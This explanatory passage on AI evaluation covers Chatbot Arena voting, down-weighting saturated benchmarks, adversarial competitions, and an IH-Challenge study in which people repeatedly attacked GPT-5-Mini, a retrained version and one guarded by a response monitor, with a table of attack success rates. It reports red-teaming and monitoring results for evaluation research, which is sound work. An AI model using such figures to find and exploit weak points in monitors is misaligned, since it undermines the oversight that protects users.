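Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has no fixed questions. Visitors enter their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. *LiveXiv* lists it among evaluations free of contamination. Its ranking also can't saturate in the usual way, because it depends on how often models beat one another. But visitors can prefer an answer that is wrong. Voters are also self-selected, so their preferences may differ from those of the public or any particular group of users.

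An easier response to aging benchmarks is to keep the old tests but give them less weight. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes weighting each benchmark by how well it currently separates the top models. A test on which many models score above 90%, as happened with the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, loses influence without anyone deciding when to retire it. This keeps a combined ranking useful, but someone still has to supply harder tests.

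### Measuring how hard each system is to fool

Bowman and Dahl do see a place for adversarial methods in competitions. People would attack several systems, and organizers would compare how hard it was to find valid errors in each. Researchers would use a non-adversarial benchmark for routine testing between competitions.

This removes the unfairness in the earlier example. Attackers who try ordinary examples would succeed 20% of the time against B and 10% against C, so C, the better model, would win. The randomized experiment with four question-answering models was close to such a competition, and writers' average success rates in it ranged from 8.8% to 20.7%.

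In the *IH-Challenge* study, people repeatedly attacked GPT-5-Mini and the version retrained to resist them, as well as the retrained version with a monitor that checks its responses:

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success rate | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Retrained | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Retrained, with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

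Retraining cut the success rate to about a third of its original level and the rate per attempt to about a quarter. The success rate alone understates the effect because attackers made more attempts against the retrained model. The benefit of the monitor is less certain. With fewer than 270 tasks per system, the difference between 11.7% and 7.1% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. Attackers also made fewer attempts when the monitor was in place, which may explain part of the difference.

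Competitions need a lot of labor to reach this precision. The three systems took about 34,000 attempts in total. For sentiment, where an attack counts only if validators confirm it, organizers would need about 6,700 examples per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 4%.

A dynamic benchmark can't be downloaded and rerun on next year's model, because each new system needs new attacks. The new system's score is comparable with earlier scores only if the attackers are as skilled and motivated as before. Organizers could check this by retesting an old system each time, as the organizers of WMT could with an old translation system, but in a study like *IH-Challenge* that would require roughly another 10,000 attempts.
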